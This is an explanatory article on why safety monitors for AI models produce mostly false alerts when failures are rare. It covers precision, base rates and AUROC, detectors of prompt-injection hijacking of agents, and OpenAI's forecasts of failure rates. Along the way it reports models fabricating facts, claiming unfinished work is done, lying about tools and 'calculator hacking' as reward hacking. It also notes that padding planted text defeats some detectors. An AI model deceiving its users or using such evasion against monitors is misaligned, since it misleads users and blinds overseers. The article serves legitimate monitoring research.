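# Base rates and detector performance when the targeted AI failure has become rare

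## What do precision, recall and base rate measure?

A safety detector is software that scores an AI model's behaviour and flags possible failures, such as a chatbot explaining how to build a weapon or a coding agent reporting tests that it never ran. Developers train their models not to do such things, but the training doesn't always work, so some also run detectors on the models' traffic. A detector run on live or recorded traffic is called a monitor. It usually scores one session at a time, meaning one conversation or one run of an agent (a language model that works in a loop and calls tools such as a browser or a code editor). Recall is the share of real failures that the detector flags, precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and the base rate is how common the failure is.

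### Kinds of detector

A text classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The classifier targets replies that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It scores each reply together with the prompt, since a reply can look harmless on its own.

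A prompted language model needs no such training. It follows written instructions to read a transcript and return a verdict or a score. For the GPT-5 system card (2025), OpenAI used a monitor that read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before or between its actions, to detect deception. OpenAI defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

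An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, instead of the text itself. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe's. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. Those probes are meant to detect users' requests for help with cyber-attacks. Other probes target the model's own conduct. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes for dishonesty on questions that a model had answered correctly when asked neutrally and then falsely when the prompt pressured it.

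### The four outcomes

A session that contains the targeted failure is a true positive if the detector flags it and a false negative, or miss, if the detector does not. A session without the failure is a false positive, or false alert, if the detector flags it and a true negative if the detector does not.

In an illustrative example, 5,000 of 100,000 sessions contain the failure, so the base rate (which some papers call prevalence) is 5%. The detector in this example flags 90% of the failures and 1% of the harmless sessions.

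| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Failure** | 4,500 true positives | 500 false negatives | 5,000 |
| **Harmless** | 950 false positives | 94,050 true negatives | 95,000 |
| **Total** | 5,450 | 94,550 | 100,000 |

Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of real failures that the detector flags (4,500 / 5,000, or 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that the detector flags (950 / 95,000, or 1%). Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are real failures (4,500 / 5,450, or about 83%).

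In the table, 17% of alerts are false even though the false-positive rate is 1%. People often confuse these two figures, but the false-positive rate is a share of all harmless sessions, while a reviewer who opens the alerts sees only the flagged sessions. Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from a single row of the table, so they don't change when the row totals do. Precision is calculated from both rows, so it falls as the failure becomes rarer.

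The share of sessions that a detector flags is easy to confuse with the other measures. In this example it is 5.45%, while the base rate is 5%. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. If almost all of that traffic was harmless, the system's false-positive rate was at most about 0.05%. Neither the base rate of weapons requests nor the system's recall can be calculated from the share flagged alone.

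Precision measured on a test set depends on how common failures are in that set. OpenAI estimated a precision of 81% and a recall of 84% for its deception monitor on an internal collection of deceptive and honest conversations. The recall should carry over to live traffic if the deception there resembles the deception in the collection. The precision carries over only if the proportion of deceptive conversations is also similar, and test sets built by developers normally contain a much higher proportion of failures than live traffic does.

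Filling in the table requires knowing which sessions are failures, and experts often disagree about that. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists who rated the model's replies to people in distress agreed with one another in 71 to 77% of cases. When experts disagree this often, some of a detector's apparent errors are cases where the correct label is itself in dispute.

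### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all sessions, flagged or not, that the detector classifies correctly. In the table, it is (4,500 + 94,050) / 100,000, or 98.55%.

If the base rate drops to 0.1%, only 100 of the 100,000 sessions contain the failure. A detector that never flags anything is right about the other 99,900, so its accuracy is 99.9%. The working detector catches 90 of the 100 failures, misses 10 and raises 999 false alerts, so it makes 1,009 errors and its accuracy is 98.99%. The detector that does nothing therefore scores better, which statisticians call the accuracy paradox. It arises because almost all the sessions are harmless, so accuracy depends almost entirely on how seldom the detector flags them.

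The F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall, ignores true negatives and so avoids this problem. But it still changes with the base rate, because precision does. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) leave it out of *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* for that reason, because misuse, which is rare in the world, is common in a benchmark designed to study it. They instead report the recall that a monitor reaches when its false-positive rate is limited to 10%. That limit is generous, since it would allow up to 9,500 false alerts on the traffic in the table.

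### What moving the threshold trades

Most detectors return a score and flag a session when that score reaches a threshold. In Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, for example, a monitor rates suspicion from 1 to 10, and the people running it choose the rating that triggers an audit. A detector's operating point is its recall and false-positive rate at the chosen threshold.

Lowering the threshold flags more sessions, both with and without the failure. Suppose that, at the 5% base rate, a lower threshold raises recall from 90% to 95% and the false-positive rate from 1% to 3%. The detector then catches 250 more failures but raises 1,900 more false alerts, and precision drops from about 83% to about 63%. A higher threshold might instead cut the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.2% and recall from 90% to 70%, which would reduce false alerts from 950 to 190 but increase missed failures from 500 to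 1,500.

A real detector's recall can depend heavily on the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that grades the misbehaviour of coding agents from 0 to 4. On 63 transcripts that OpenAI had labelled as borderline cases of grade 3, the monitor's recall was 69% with the threshold at 3 and 98.2% with the threshold at 2. However, the lower threshold also flags more transcripts to read, and OpenAI's reviewers mainly read those graded 3 and 4.

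A prompted model that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, but changing its prompt has a similar effect. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tested monitors with a few worked examples added to their instructions. The examples could reduce misses, but often with substantially more false alarms.

The right balance between precision and recall depends on how much harm each error does. *ScopeJudge* (2026) deals with monitors that check the tool calls of security-testing agents before they run. If the monitor misses a violation, the agent acts outside its authorised scope. A false alert sends a legitimate call to a human for review, which does little harm once, but many false alerts can tire the reviewer into approving calls out of habit. The paper therefore recommends two operating points, a cheap setting that keeps recall high and another that raises recall as far as possible before precision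 collapses.

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless session. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on a threshold or the base rate, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how well one will perform in use. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification at a 2% false-positive rate and 18.9% at a 1% rate.

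Much of the difficulty usually comes from hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that resemble failures. Kramár and colleagues chose to study cyber-attacks partly because harmful requests look so much like the ordinary work of people who defend computer systems. A threshold low enough to catch the attackers is therefore likely to flag many defenders too.

### Messages, sessions and users

The same events give different rates depending on the unit counted. Suppose 20,000 people each hold five sessions with a model, and the model sends ten messages per session. If 100 of those sessions, all from different people, contain one bad message each, the failure rate is 0.01% per message, 0.1% per session and 0.5% per user.

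Published base rates also vary with the unit of measurement. OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of ChatGPT messages and among 0.07% of users active in a given week.

A detector's error rates also depend on the unit being counted. *AgentDecept* counts its probe's catches per agent run but its false positives per turn, that is, per step of a run. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns and its errors are independent, a harmless run of 20 turns has an 18% chance of at least one false flag. Errors within a run tend to cluster, so the true figure would probably be lower, but it could still be many times the 1% rate per turn. Anyone who plans to review whole runs needs the false positive rate per run.

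A rate per session also may not show whether a monitor raised its flag in time. Pramod and colleagues trace an agent that commits at message 25 to sending a phishing email and finishes stealing data at message 68. Ordinary recall counts a first flag at message 71 as a catch, even though the data is already gone. They therefore give credit only when the first flag falls between the point where the agent first commits to a harmful action and the point where it completes the goal. By that standard, every monitor they tried did poorly on attacks in which a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests.

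### Three ways a failure can be rare

A failure gets through when a user creates an occasion for it, the model fails, and no other safeguard stops it. The base rate is the product of three shares, which are the share of sessions that offer the occasion, the share of those in which the model fails, and the share of failures that no other safeguard stops. If 2% of 100,000 sessions offer the occasion, the model fails in a tenth of those, and a filter stops half of the failures, then there are 2,000 occasions and 200 failures, of which 100 get through, so the base rate is 0.1%. Very different combinations of the three shares can produce the same base rate.

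The model may seldom show the targeted failure. OpenAI trained GPT-5's reasoning model on tasks it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting this. In a test that asked about images but withheld them, the earlier model, o3, answered deceptively 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the newer model. In conversations representative of real use, OpenAI's monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of the newer model's. The test's rates are much higher partly because every test question gives the model an occasion to deceive, which ordinary use does not.

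Tyagi and Heimersheim distinguish two possible explanations for a low rate of this kind. Training may have removed the behaviour. Or the model may still be disposed to it and show it only rarely, or only when it expects not to be caught. The number of failures can be the same in both cases, but in the second it is weak evidence of what the model will do once circumstances change.

A failure may be rare because users seldom create the situations in which it can occur. The mental-health figures above describe users' messages, and the model can fail only in conversations where such messages appear. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations of this kind, OpenAI's automated graders judged 92% of the updated model's answers compliant, leaving 8% noncompliant. Multiplying that 8% by the 0.01% of messages would not give a base rate, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their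 difficulty. The two figures do show that a failure can be very rare in traffic even when the model is still fairly prone to it in the relevant conversations.

Another safeguard may also stop the failure before it reaches the detector. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations with the previous model, had the new model regenerate the last reply, and estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns would potentially violate its harassment policy. That estimate covers the model alone, and OpenAI expects a lower rate in production, where other protections also operate. A monitor placed behind those protections would receive fewer failures than one in front of them. If a filter broke, the monitor's base rate would rise suddenly even though the model hadn't changed.

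Developers train each new model to avoid the failures of earlier ones, so the behaviour that a detector targets becomes rare. The detector still scores every session.

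## Why are most alerts false when a failure is rare?

False alerts come from harmless sessions, and when a failure is rare, almost every session is harmless. Correct alerts come from sessions where the failure occurs, so their number falls as the failure becomes rarer. A detector's alerts can therefore go from mostly correct to mostly false even if the detector stays the same.

### The formula for precision

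Write p for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate. Precision is the probability of a failure given a flag, and Bayes' theorem, the rule for reversing a conditional probability, gives it as

P(failure | flag) = P(flag | failure) × P(failure) / P(flag)

The two terms on top are R and p. The term below is the share of all sessions that the detector flags, which has two parts: flagged failures make up a share pR of all sessions, and flagged harmless sessions make up (1 − p)F. Putting these in gives

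precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

In the running example at a 5% base rate, pR is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 and (1 − p)F is 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095. Precision is 0.045 / 0.0545, or 83%, which matches the alert counts in the table of outcomes.

The same result is easier to use as odds, meaning the probability of a failure divided by the probability of a harmless session. Before a flag the odds are p / (1 − p). Dividing pR by (1 − p)F gives the odds among flagged sessions, so

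odds after a flag = odds before it × R/F

Statisticians call R/F the likelihood ratio. In the running example it is 0.9 / 0.01, or 90, so a flag multiplies the odds of a failure by 90 whatever the base rate. At a 5% base rate, the odds start at 1 to 19 and end at 90 to 19, so most alerts are correct. At a 0.1% base rate, they start at 1 to 999 and end at 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11, so most alerts are false.

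### One detector at four base rates

The table shows how the running example's detector, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, performs on 100,000 sessions as the base rate falls. The numbers are illustrative.

| Base rate | Failures | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 950 | 83% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
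| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

Correct alerts fall by a factor of 500 from the top row to the bottom. False alerts rise slightly, because sessions that used to contain the failure are now harmless, and the detector can flag them by mistake. Correct and false alerts are equal at a base rate of about 1.1%, and below that most alerts are false.

The total number of alerts soon levels off. It drops from 1,089 to 1,009 between the last two rows, so someone who watched only this total would hardly notice that the failure had become ten times rarer.

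Keeping R and F fixed in the table is a simplification. If training removes the blatant failures first, the remaining ones may be harder to catch. Recall would then fall along with the base rate, lowering precision further.

### How low the false-positive rate has to be

Half of all alerts are correct when pR = (1 − p)F, where p is the base rate, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate. For a rare failure, 1 − p is close to 1, so the false-positive rate has to be about pR. At a base rate of 0.1% and 90% recall, that is 0.09%, or 90 false alerts in 100,000 sessions instead of the 999 that a 1% false-positive rate would produce. At a base rate of 0.01%, it is 0.009%, or nine false alerts. Each tenfold drop in the base rate requires a tenfold drop in the false-positive rate to keep precision the same.

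Better recall barely improves precision. At a base rate of 0.1%, raising recall (R) from 90% to 100% increases the correct alerts from 90 to 100 and precision from 8.3% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate (F) to a tenth of its value, with recall unchanged, raises precision to 47%. R can't exceed 1, so raising it from 0.9 to 1 increases the ratio R/F by only a ninth, whereas F can shrink many times over.

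Giving up some recall can even be worthwhile. At the higher threshold from the earlier example, with a 0.2% false-positive rate and 70% recall, the likelihood ratio rises from 90 to 350, and precision at a 0.1% base rate rises from 8% to 26%. However, the detector misses 20 more of every 100 failures.

### The problem in computer security

People who defend computer networks faced this problem long before anyone monitored language models. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) analyzes it for software that raises an alarm when someone breaks into a computer system. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they ignore how rare a condition is in judging what a positive test means. The paper's introductory example is a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. A person who tests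 positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

For intrusions, he imagined a small installation with a few dozen computers and users that records a million log entries a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving about ten log entries, an estimate he took from an earlier study of intrusion traces. Grouping the entries in tens gives 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions, so the base rate is 0.002%.

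Axelsson then calculated precision, which he called the Bayesian detection rate, for different false-alarm rates. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false-alarm rate but with 70% recall, 58% of alarms would still be real. A false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would produce 100 false alarms a day and a precision of about 2%. On this installation, the running example's detector would raise roughly 1,000 false alarms a day and fewer than two real ones.

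He concluded that such a system is limited more by how well it suppresses false alarms than by how well it recognises intrusions. He also argued for judging the false-alarm rate against the number of intrusions one expects to find, because almost any detector looks good when judged against the number of harmless events.

Axelsson compared his target with the results of three published studies. All the anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual for a user or a machine, had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. A few other systems came close to the target, but he doubted that their results would hold elsewhere. In one of the studies, a large test commissioned by the US defence research agency DARPA, detection rates fell sharply on new kinds of attack, while false alarms did not increase. He suspected that false alarms did not increase because the testers had changed the attacks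 but not the ordinary traffic, so the test included no harmless activity that was new to the detectors.

Axelsson acknowledged that the installation and its two intrusions a day were assumptions, and he treated every intrusion as equally easy to detect. The algebra doesn't depend on these details, but the false-alarm rate the detector needs changes in proportion to the assumed number of intrusions.

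### Why AUROC hides the effect

AUROC, the most common summary of a detector's performance, does not show that a larger share of alerts are false when failures are rarer. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Neither rate depends on the base rate, so the curve is the same whether half the sessions contain the failure or one in 10,000 does.

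Most of the area under the ROC curve also comes from thresholds that nobody could use on a rare failure. At a base rate of 0.1%, at least half the alerts can be correct only if the false-positive rate is below about 0.1%. That range is a thousandth of the horizontal axis, so performance there can add at most 0.001 to the AUROC. Axelsson cut off the horizontal axis of his two ROC plots, at 5% in one and 0.01% in the other, to make the relevant part visible.

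McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write AUROC as 1 minus the average false-positive rate when the threshold is set at the score of each failure in turn. If the scores of failures and of harmless sessions both followed bell curves of the same width, the running example's detector would have an AUROC of about 0.995, so on average 0.5% of harmless sessions would score higher than a given failure. At a base rate of 0.1%, 100,000 sessions would contain 100 failures, and an average of about 500 harmless sessions would score higher than each one.

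Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, demonstrated the effect by simulation. They drew scores for 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, then repeated this with 10,000 negatives. The ROC curves did not change. At the same point on one curve, where the classifier caught half the positives, precision was about 75% in the balanced data and 25% in the imbalanced data. Two of the simulated classifiers also had the same AUROC of 0.8, although one placed far more positives among its highest scores.

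### Precision-recall curves and the dispute about them

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, so it changes with the base rate. The area under the curve (AUPRC) can also be written as the mean precision when the threshold is set at each failure's score in turn. A detector that scores at random has an AUPRC equal to the base rate.

AUROC and AUPRC can rank detectors differently. Saito and Rehmsmeier re-tested five programs that search genomes for microRNA genes, on a set where 111 of about 13,500 candidates were real. The program with the best AUROC, 0.886, had an AUPRC of 0.054. Another had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but about twice the AUPRC, 0.106. Someone planning to check the top candidates in a laboratory would have done better with the second program. Saito and Rehmsmeier also found that 22 of 33 genome-wide studies with imbalanced data had used ROC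 curves or their area, and four had used precision-recall curves.

McDermott and colleagues dispute the rule of thumb, drawn from findings like these, that AUPRC is the better measure whenever positives are rare. They show that AUROC and AUPRC differ in which mistakes they weigh most heavily, and that rarity is not the reason to choose one over the other. If sessions are ranked by score and a harmless session sits just above a failure, swapping the two improves AUROC by the same amount wherever they are in the ranking. The swap improves AUPRC more near the top, because AUPRC divides the false-positive rate at each threshold by the share of sessions flagged there, which is small near the top.

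That emphasis also favours groups in which positives are common. McDermott and colleagues prove that if positives are much rarer in one group than in another, and the scores in the rarer group are well calibrated, the correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly lie within the group where positives are common. In a simulation with positives at 5% in one group and 1% in the other, selecting for AUPRC favoured the first group, and under the more realistic of two procedures the ranking within the second got worse. The effect on four real datasets was weaker, and mixed where the groups differed little. The paper is about fairness between groups of people, but the same reasoning should apply to a developer that runs one detector on two products. If the failure is common among coding agents and very rare in chat, choosing the detector by AUPRC will tend to improve it for the coding agents.

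The rule of thumb is also poorly sourced. A search of more than 1.5 million papers found 424 that made the claim, 167 of them without a citation. The most cited source was Davis and Goadrich's *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (2006). McDermott and colleagues point out that this paper argues that the precision-recall curve can be more informative when positives are rare, but never recommends the area under it over AUROC.

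The dispute is only about which single number to use when comparing detectors. McDermott and colleagues accept that a high AUROC can be misleading about how a detector will perform in use. They recommend AUROC when neither the setting nor the harm from each kind of error is known yet. They also recommend it when misses are especially harmful, because the threshold will then be low and mistakes near the top of the ranking won't change which failures get through. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are the more harmful error and fairness between groups is not a concern.

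For a monitor, the choice between AUROC and AUPRC depends on where the threshold will be. If reviewers can read only the hundred highest-scoring sessions, mistakes near the top of the ranking matter most, and AUPRC reflects them. Neither area gives the precision those reviewers will see. Calculating that requires the formula, with R and F measured at the threshold in use and an estimate of the base rate.

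### A test on hijacked agents

Published evaluations of agent monitors seldom include this calculation. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines eleven of them. A hijacked agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in something it reads, such as an email or a web page, and the detectors look for signs of this in the record of the agent's tool calls. In test sets that also included normal runs, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Six evaluations reported no test on data from a second benchmark or source, and the other five reported only partial tests of this kind. The eleven were found through targeted searches, which may have missed others.

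They then ran their own tests on two public benchmarks. AgentDrift contains 12,536 synthetic agent runs, including 5,536 successful hijacks and 1,500 hard negatives. A Llama model generated the runs, which cover five domains, such as banking and email. AgentDojo supplied 2,294 compromised and 392 harmless runs recorded from five commercial models. They scored each run as a whole, after it had finished.

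The simplest trained detector was a logistic regression, a weighted sum of features, that used ten facts about the agent's behaviour, such as the number of tool calls and the length of the tools' outputs. A second version added the number of calls to each tool. A small neural network took the sequence of tools as input, and another logistic regression used every word of the record. Each of these detectors had its threshold set at the score that flagged 80% of the attacks in the training data.

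They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta. At each step, it prompts a language model to judge whether the agent's latest action serves some aim other than the user's, given the original request and the earlier steps. If it flags any step, it flags the whole run. They ran it once with Llama 3.3 70B and once with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The table shows results on AgentDrift, with precision calculated for traffic in which 2% of runs are hijacked.

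| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Tool sequence | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Full text | 0.999 | 76.3% | none flagged | at least 77% |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck, Claude | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

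The detector that combined behaviour with tool counts had an AUROC of 0.879, which many papers would report as a good result. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every correct one. Precision was this low because the detector flagged 77.1% of attacks but also 19.2% of non-attacks, so a flag multiplied the odds of an attack by only about 4 (the likelihood ratio). On a test set that was half attacks, the same detector would have a precision of 80%. Abbasi and colleagues calculate that its precision would be 0.4% at an attack rate of 0.1%.

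Precision depended on the mix of harmless runs as well as on the attack rate. The combined detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of the hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 0.039 if they were all hard negatives. With the benchmark's own mix, in which 27% of harmless runs were hard negatives, it was 0.076. The F in the formula is therefore an average over the kinds of harmless session in the traffic, so two organisations with the same detector and attack rate can get very different precision. For this reason, the authors recommend stating the mix behind every precision figure.

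The full-text detector raised no false alerts on the 825 harmless test runs, but its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.4%, so the table gives only a lower limit for its precision. Its success is also little evidence that it can detect hijacking, because the program that generated AgentDrift used a different template for each category of run, and the detector had learned the templates. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless training runs that weren't hard negatives and in under 5% of the attacked ones.

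### New tools and a second benchmark

A detector in use will encounter tools that were not in its training data. Abbasi and colleagues tested this by hiding the names of a growing share of the tools. With every tool known, the sequence detector ranked runs best (AUROC 0.936), followed by the combined detector (0.879) and the behaviour-only detector (0.830). With every tool hidden, the order reversed. The behaviour-only detector stayed at 0.830 because it never used tool names, while the combined detector dropped to 0.787 and the sequence detector to 0.674. The order switched when roughly half the tool calls involved unknown tools.

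The sequence detector represents every unfamiliar tool with the same "unknown" marker. This marker never appeared in training, so the detector had not learned values for it, and the untrained values happened to push harmless runs towards being classified as attacks. The false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. At that rate, if 2% of runs were attacks, at most 2.7% of alerts would be correct, even if the detector caught every attack. Randomly replacing a fifth of the tool names with the marker during training mostly fixed the problem. The retrained detector's false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% however many tools were hidden, although its AUROC still fell to 0.794.

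Holding out a whole domain with all its tools produced similar reversals. In all five held-out domains, the combined detector ranked runs worse than the behaviour-only one, and the sequence detector did worse still. AgentDrift is an extreme case because its domains share no tools. In a comparable test on recorded AgentDojo runs, the combined detector did not consistently do worse than the behaviour-only one.

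Most of the signal that remained useful when all the tools were new came from the length of the tools' outputs, which an attacker can change. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the planted text in each attacked run, the combined detector's recall fell from 77% to 3%, and the sequence detector's fell to zero. They did not check whether the padded instructions would still hijack an agent.

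Detectors did even worse when tested on a different benchmark. Every detector trained on AgentDrift scored between 0.47 and 0.52 AUROC on AgentDojo, which is no better than guessing. The same kinds of detector reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo runs, so the task was learnable. But the best of these again depended on surface features. Five fixed phrases occurred in 99.6% of AgentDojo's compromised runs and in none of the harmless ones, so a detector could score almost perfectly by searching for them. The benchmarks differ in their tools, attacks, source of runs and definition of a compromised run, and we can't tell from the study which difference caused the failure.

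AlignmentCheck, which had trained on neither benchmark, did transfer, with an AUROC on AgentDojo of 0.930 with Llama and 0.934 with Claude. It may generalise because it judges whether each action serves the user's request and never sees the text that the tools return, but the study was not designed to show that. Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so the result may overstate its performance.

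At a 2% attack rate, most of the detector's alerts would still be false. With Llama, it caught 90% of compromised AgentDojo runs but also flagged 17.3% of harmless ones, for a precision of 9.6%. With Claude, it flagged only 3.8% of harmless runs, and precision rose to 32%. That estimate has a wide uncertainty range, from 20% to 59%, because the false alert rate was measured on only 392 harmless runs. The better result did not carry over to AgentDrift, where the same Claude version flagged 31.3% of harmless runs and had a precision of 5.4%.

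The 2% attack rate is an assumption, and the precision figures were calculated from the formula rather than measured in live traffic. The study covers one pair of benchmarks in one direction, without attackers who adapt to the detector. Most of its analyses were re-runs of work whose approximate outcome the authors already knew, except for AlignmentCheck, where they registered their predictions beforehand. Apart from AlignmentCheck, the detectors were their own or, in one case, a reimplementation of a published design, so the low figures do not measure the performance of the detectors in the eleven evaluations. The conclusion that a detector with a high AUROC can produce mostly false alerts does not depend on these choices, because it follows from the arithmetic for any detector with similar error rates.

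*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict an agent's misconduct from the innocent-looking steps before it, also reports precision at a stated base rate, here 8%. Gemma3-27B missed 14% of the unethical runs, but only 35% of its alerts would be correct. GPT-5.4 raised no false alerts but missed 31% of the unethical runs. None of the seven monitors in the main comparison missed 25% or less while reaching a precision of at least 70%. The 8% comes from studies of how often users make malicious requests, which the authors used as the closest available proxy for how often models misbehave.

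## How rare are failures in deployed models, and how is that known?

The precision formula requires a base rate, which usually only the developer can measure, because only the developer sees the traffic. OpenAI has published detailed figures for its GPT-5 models. In ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4, OpenAI's automated graders flagged invented facts in about 320 of every 100,000 replies and unsafe help with self-harm in about 4.

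### Simulating a deployment

OpenAI makes such estimates before a release as well as after it. The method, which it announced in June 2026 under the name deployment simulation, replays old conversations with the new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set it out in five steps:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message (the prefix) and discard the rest.
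2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, old or new, the researchers fix the instructions of a grader, here GPT-5 Thinking, which labels the last reply. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

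The prefixes are a random sample of real use, so the forecast avoids the inflation that comes from choosing test prompts for their difficulty. The simulation covers only one reply and omits the user's response to it, but longer simulations gave no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, spread over four releases. It excludes conversations from business customers, OpenAI's API and the coding product Codex, as well as conversations with attached files and those of users who don't let OpenAI train on their data. The rates therefore describe ordinary consumer chat. The graders looked for 20 categories of behaviour, of which 11 were disallowed content and most of the others were forms of deception.

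The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies. The forecast for GPT-5.4 comes from running that model on prefixes from conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming unfinished work is done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
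| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Even the most common of these, at 0.32%, is well below the base rate of about 1.1% at which half the alerts in the running example would be correct. But these rates are per reply, and the rates per session would be higher.

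### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared forecast and observed rates across 60 pairs of category and release. The two had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, an error of that size would give a forecast of about 15 or 7 per 100,000.

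A high correlation is fairly easy to reach because some categories are more than a hundred times as common as others. A forecaster who knew only that invented facts are common and extremism is rare would do well. It is harder to predict the rates more accurately than a forecaster who assumes that each one will stay the same as under the previous model.

Williams and colleagues preregistered that comparison as their first hypothesis, and the results did not support it. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. The simulation scored better than GPT-5.2's old rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). A few large categories dominate this average. The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but it also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose. These two results nearly cancel in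 the average, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference.

Many rates hardly changed between the two models, which makes "no change" a strong forecast. The simulation had a smaller error than that forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. For disallowed content, it correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes over three releases, while OpenAI's existing tests with difficult prompts got seven right. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change, so a developer can't use the simulation's forecasts only for those categories.

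The team also revised its GPT-5.4 forecasts in April 2026, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The estimates OpenAI published at launch in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) were lower than the rates later observed for ten of the eleven kinds of disallowed content. For emotional reliance, meaning replies that encourage an unhealthy dependence on the model, the estimate was 9.6 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 32.1. OpenAI had expected production rates to be lower than its estimates. Part of the gap may come from changes in sampling or grading, since the card and the later paper also give different rates for GPT-5.2.

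### Calculator hacking

The largest error concerned a failure OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. OpenAI classifies it as reward hacking, which means earning reward in training without doing what the developers wanted.

The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2 to 1.7 in GPT-5.4. The actual rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

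To find out why, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations. The model and prefixes were the same as in production, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors, including this one, came mainly from the simulation rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfectly faithful simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference, which they have since fixed, between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that runs ChatGPT. Tool misuse is probably sensitive to such differences because it depends on how the tool is set up.

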